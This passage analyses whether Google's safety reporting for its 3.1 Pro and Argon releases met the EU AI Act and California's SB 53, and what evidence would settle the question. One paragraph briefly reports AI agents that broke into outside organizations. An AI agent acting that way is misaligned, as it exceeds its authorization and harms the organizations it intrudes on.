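No regulator appears to have published a finding that Google broke the EU rules or SB 53, or to have announced a formal complaint about these documents. The British government did not rule on the voluntary pledges either. The possible problems with the 3.1 Pro and Argon releases come from comparing Google's publication dates with the text of SB 53.

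The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gave the date as 1 September and said that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright. Google may well have been one of them, but receiving a request would not mean that it had been accused of wrongdoing.

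Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews report, said the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that broke into outside organizations, and had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. The summary does not name Google, but the case shows that the AI Office is willing to ask for more than a company has chosen to publish.

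Complaints about Google could still come from other sources. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission had opened channels for the public, companies that build on these models and whistleblowers. An enforcement case could reveal what Google gave regulators and when, including whether the AI Office received a full report on 3.1 Pro.

Internal records would be the best evidence of what happened in April 2025. A pre-launch draft of the frontier safety results with a planned publication date would support Google's account. A written order to staff from April to publish the results earlier than planned would support the critics.

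Google's behavior where the laws don't apply would also help to separate the explanations. If Google published a detailed report on a model that fell below both computing thresholds and drew little press attention, that would be good evidence of company policy. So would continued reporting if a federal law overrode SB 53, which by its own terms yields to federal law where the two conflict. If Google's public reports became shorter after such a change while its models kept improving, the legal explanation would look much stronger.
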